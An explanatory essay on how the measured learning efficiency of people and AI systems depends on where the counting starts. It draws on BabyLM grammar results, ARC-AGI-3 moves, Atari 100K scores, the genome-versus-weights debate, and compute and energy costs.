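A teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours, as in Sutskever's example, has already spent 16 or 17 years seeing, moving and riding in cars. She learns very quickly if we count from her first lesson, but counting from birth adds all those years to the ten hours. Any measure of learning efficiency therefore depends on where the counting starts, and that choice can decide whether a person or an AI system is rated the more efficient learner.

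### From birth or from the new task

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research finding that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. At the same rate, a person would have heard about 180 million by 18. This estimate is rough because it leaves out reading and assumes a constant rate. Developers typically train large language models on trillions of words, and even two trillion is about 11,000 times the person's total. Developers usually count in tokens. At 1.3 tokens per English word, the rate used in *Right Tool, Right Job* (Wasserman and Beauchemin, 2026), the model's total would be 2.6 trillion tokens and the person's about 230 million.

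The result is different if we count from the start of a new task. GPT-6 Astra needed about 52% fewer moves than the median successful player on the levels it completed in its best-known run on ARC-AGI-3.

| Counting from | Person | Language model | Who needed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth, or the start of training | About 180 million words | At least 2 trillion words | The person, by a factor of about 11,000 |
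| The first move of an unfamiliar game | 100 moves | About 48 moves | The model, by a factor of about 2 |

The word count is for large language models in general, and the move count is for Astra alone.

Counting the text a model trained on before the test can also change which of two models appears to need less data. BabyLM is a yearly contest, first held in 2023, to train language models on no more than 100 million words. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the organizers considered replacing fine-tuning on some tasks with zero-shot prompts, which pose a task without worked examples. They decided against it because models trained on so little text don't develop a robust capacity for learning in context. They still fine-tune each model for these tasks, on up to 10,000 examples per task. The models may not need that many, but a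 large language model can often do a new task after seeing a handful. So the small models have used far less text before the task than a large language model, but probably need far more examples to learn it.

Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research on induction heads, the parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Learning in context depends on these heads, which develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at least ten times as much language as our 18-year-old has heard. A large model can therefore learn quickly from examples partly because it has already trained on a lot of text.

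### What a word count leaves out

The factor of 11,000 compares what went into the person and the model, not what each learned. A large model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of tax law, and no 18-year-old knows all of that. To compare efficiency, a tester has to measure how much experience each learner needed to reach the same level of the same skill.

Children also learn from much more than words. LeCun treats the optic nerve as a million fibres. If each carried only one bit per second, a person awake for 16 hours a day would take in about 47 terabytes through one eye by the age of 18. A model trained on two trillion words of text, at six bytes a word, gets 12 terabytes, which is less than the person. But most of what a person sees repeats what they saw a moment before, and people who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason, so vision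 can't explain most of the gap in language.

Every person also has to go through her own childhood, whereas a developer trains a model once and can run any number of copies. Dividing the training words among 20,000 copies gives 100 million words each, fewer than the person has heard. A company comparing the cost of workers might reasonably count this way, but it would be a strange way to judge how well the training method learns, because making more copies doesn't improve the method.

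### Childhood, evolution or both

A language model starts with random weights, while hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a newborn baby's brain. One can therefore argue that pretraining has to supply what humans get from both evolution and childhood, and that comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

Chollet thinks evolution passes on rather little knowledge of particular tasks. He describes natural selection as an extremely narrow channel, which can pass on information only about features of the world that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. Most of what it has passed on is core knowledge, much of which other primates share. The size of the genome supports this view. The genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and it has to specify a whole body. The weights of the largest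 Llama 3.1 model, stored at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes. No genome contains the rules of Python or the tax code, so a person who knows them must have learned them during her life.

The strongest reply is that a genome can save a learner a lot of effort without containing any answers. It can specify how to learn, such as what to pay attention to, what to be curious about and how much to change after a mistake. A short program might be enough for that, but finding it could take an enormous search. Evolution's search used the lives of all our ancestors and of all the animals that left no descendants. The genome's small size shows that little information survived this search, but not how much experience went into it.

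The same distinction applies to models. Two trillion words go into pretraining, and the weights are what remains. One could fairly compare the words with all those ancestral lives, or the weights with the genome and everything a brain has stored since birth. Comparing a model's whole training text with the size of a genome mixes what went in with what remains.

For a model trained on two trillion words, Chollet's formula would count only what those words taught it about the task. He also says a tester should adjust for inherited knowledge but treat inherited strategies for learning as part of intelligence itself. If people get full credit for the learning strategies they inherited through evolution, it seems inconsistent to deny a model credit for the ones it acquired from text.

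But pretraining leaves both knowledge and strategies in a model's weights, and nobody can yet separate them. It gives a model some of what people get from evolution and childhood, and a good deal of what they get from school and professional training. Research on induction heads gives a rough idea of the proportions. A basic mechanism for learning in context appears by five billion tokens, about 0.2% of a training run of 2.6 trillion. If the rest of the training mainly added knowledge, pretraining would resemble schooling much more than evolution, but a model may keep getting better at learning in context long after the mechanism first appears.

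### Grammar from 100 million words

Researchers can avoid part of this argument by training a model on roughly as much data as a person gets and testing what it learns. BabyLM does this for language. It has had tracks for 100 million and 10 million words from the start, and since 2025 it has also limited how many times a model can train on the same text. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set the limits at 1 billion words for the larger track and 100 million for the smaller, including repeats, which usually means ten passes. They consider hundreds of passes an implausible model of how children learn language, and extra passes had also helped groups with more computing power.

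The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was the best of the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed. As The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* explains, GPT learns by predicting the next word and BERT by filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence; GPT-BERT does both.

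| Learner | Words in the training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | Close to 90% |

Ten times as much text added only five points, so the model learned most of this grammar from its first 10 million words. A machine can learn common grammar without trillions of words, but constructions that children seldom hear are harder to learn. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, and even with 50 million words it did hardly better than chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores on grammar still require "inhuman amounts of data".

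They also found that it made little consistent difference whether the training text was mostly speech, including speech to children, or mostly writing such as Wikipedia. This suggests the models learn differently from children, or miss something in speech that children learn from. It also means that a model trained on as many words as a child encounters isn't necessarily learning under the same conditions as a child.

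Progress since GPT-BERT has been modest. In the 2025 contest, the winner on language tasks in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4, while the organizers' versions of GPT-BERT reached 63.0. In the smaller track, the winner beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3 with a method that tends to hide the words that are hardest for the model to predict. Many entrants arranged the text from easy to hard, but this seldom helped much. The 2026 edition added Dutch and Chinese. Wasserman and Beauchemin report that the best English BLiMP score on its leaderboard in May was 80.75%, below what GPT-BERT had achieved. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate Chinese contest with 18 teams, in which models of BERT's type won all three tracks.

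Even a strict word limit doesn't settle what a model knew beforehand. A third of the training text for GPT-BERT's winning entry came from Cosmopedia, which another language model wrote after learning from far more than 100 million words. The 2026 rules also allow a larger model to act as a teacher. The text the teacher writes for the student counts towards the student's limit, but the text the teacher learned from counts only if the student can see the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. There is some logic to leaving out the teacher's training text, since nobody counts the books a mother has read towards the number of words her child has learned from. So far the teachers haven't helped enough to matter, because no entry that used one in 2025 outperformed those in the main 100-million-word track.

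### Two hours of play

The best-known comparison for games is the one Brenden Lake and colleagues made in 2017 with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's program DQN had trained on 200 million frames of the game, or more than 900 hours of play, but it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours.

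The human player already knew what ice and water are, could recognize a half-built igloo and had probably played many other games. DQN started with random weights and received only the pixels and the score. So the comparison showed how much more experience DQN needed, but it couldn't show how much of the player's advantage came from learning faster and how much from knowing more at the start.

Researchers later fixed the amount of play instead. Their usual test, Atari 100K, gives a program 400,000 frames of each of 26 games, including Frostbite. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts this at 1.85 hours of play per game, a five-hundredth of what DQN had. Scores run from 0 for random moves to 1 for a human reference player, and can go higher. In 2021, EfficientZero became the first program to exceed the human level on average. It learns a model of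 the game and uses it to look ahead before each move. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, held the record in July 2025. Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), from 2023, also passed the human level, without using a learned model to plan.

On these games, programs need no more play than people do, although they start without any knowledge of ice or igloos. That is a striking change since Frostbite, but Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, note that the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. The limit on play also applies only to the final training run, so it leaves out the years researchers have spent designing and adjusting programs for the same games. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, some of the credit belongs to the researchers.

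Program designers can import other knowledge too. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) gave a game-playing program a memory for earlier frames and tried several ways of summarizing the stored frames. Networks already trained to classify photographs worked better than shrinking the picture, although photographs look nothing like Atari games. A count of game frames leaves out those photographs, so a tester who relied on it alone would mistake some of this borrowed knowledge for faster learning.

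### Computing, time and energy

Experience is only one of the resources a learner uses. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared three programs that each had the same two hours of play: BBF, BBF with a much larger network, and MeanQ-BBF, which averages five BBF networks' estimates of how good each move is.

| Program | Score (human = 1) | Computing (BBF = 1) | Score per unit of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
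| MeanQ-BBF | 0.96 | 8.1 | 0.12 |
| BBF | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 |
| BBF with a larger network | 0.72 | 14.0 | 0.05 |

MeanQ-BBF ranks first if we count the amount of play, but BBF ranks first by a wide margin if we count computing. A firm training a real robot, which wears out and needs supervision, might pay for eight times the computing to get more from each hour of play. A firm with a free simulator would choose BBF and let it play for longer. BBF might also do better with more computing, since it works best when it goes over its past play four times as intensively as it did here. Feigenbaum and colleagues didn't have the budget to try that.

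BabyLM sets no limit on computing. Choshen and colleagues say that entrants would find it hard to calculate how much computing they used, and that by some estimates the entries are unlikely to use more than a child's brain does.

Measuring learning by time favours machines. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, a faster learner than human champions because it passed their level within days, while they had trained for years. It also says that current methods need a very large number of samples for every new task. Both claims are true, because a computer can play many games while a person plays one. A program that learns from little experience isn't necessarily fast, either. EMERALD, the program in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, needs 17 hours on a graphics card to learn Breakout from less than two hours of play.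 The program of Clark and colleagues processes 500 times as many frames within a day, on a somewhat faster card.

The energy comparison also depends on where we start counting. The kind of card EMERALD uses draws about 350 watts, so it uses about 6 kilowatt-hours in 17 hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so two hours of practice take 0.04 kilowatt-hours, about 150 times less than the card. But EMERALD started from nothing. If we include the 18 years in which the player learned to see and to use her hands, her brain has used over 3,000 kilowatt-hours, about 500 times as much as the card. Counting her whole childhood as practice for Breakout would be absurd, because she uses what she learned for everything else she does, and counting all of a language model's pretraining toward one new task is the same mistake.

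### Choosing where to start

To measure how efficient a training method is, researchers should count from random weights and include everything the system learned from, such as pretrained parts and text written by other models. They should also compare methods on the same skill, as BabyLM and Atari 100K do. This count matters most where data are scarce. If only 2,000 patients have ever had a disease, a method that needs a million records is no use, however well it has worked on web text. By this measure, people are still well ahead in language, but programs have roughly caught up on some simple games.

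A hospital choosing between two finished systems needs to know how many examples each will take to learn the hospital's new record format, how much that will cost and how good the result will be. It should count only the examples and costs that come after delivery, because the price already covers the training on trillions of words. But the test result will apply only to work about as unfamiliar to the system as the test was. A model may learn a new tax form from three examples because it has seen thousands of other forms, and then need 300 for a kind of record unlike anything in its training.

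Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account what a system already knew about the task, which nobody can measure in a large model. Neither count quite captures this. Counting from random weights includes everything the system has read, most of it irrelevant to the task, while counting from delivery leaves all of it out. Astra's 48 moves to a person's 100 are therefore useful to a buyer who wants a system to play games, but they are weaker evidence of intelligence.
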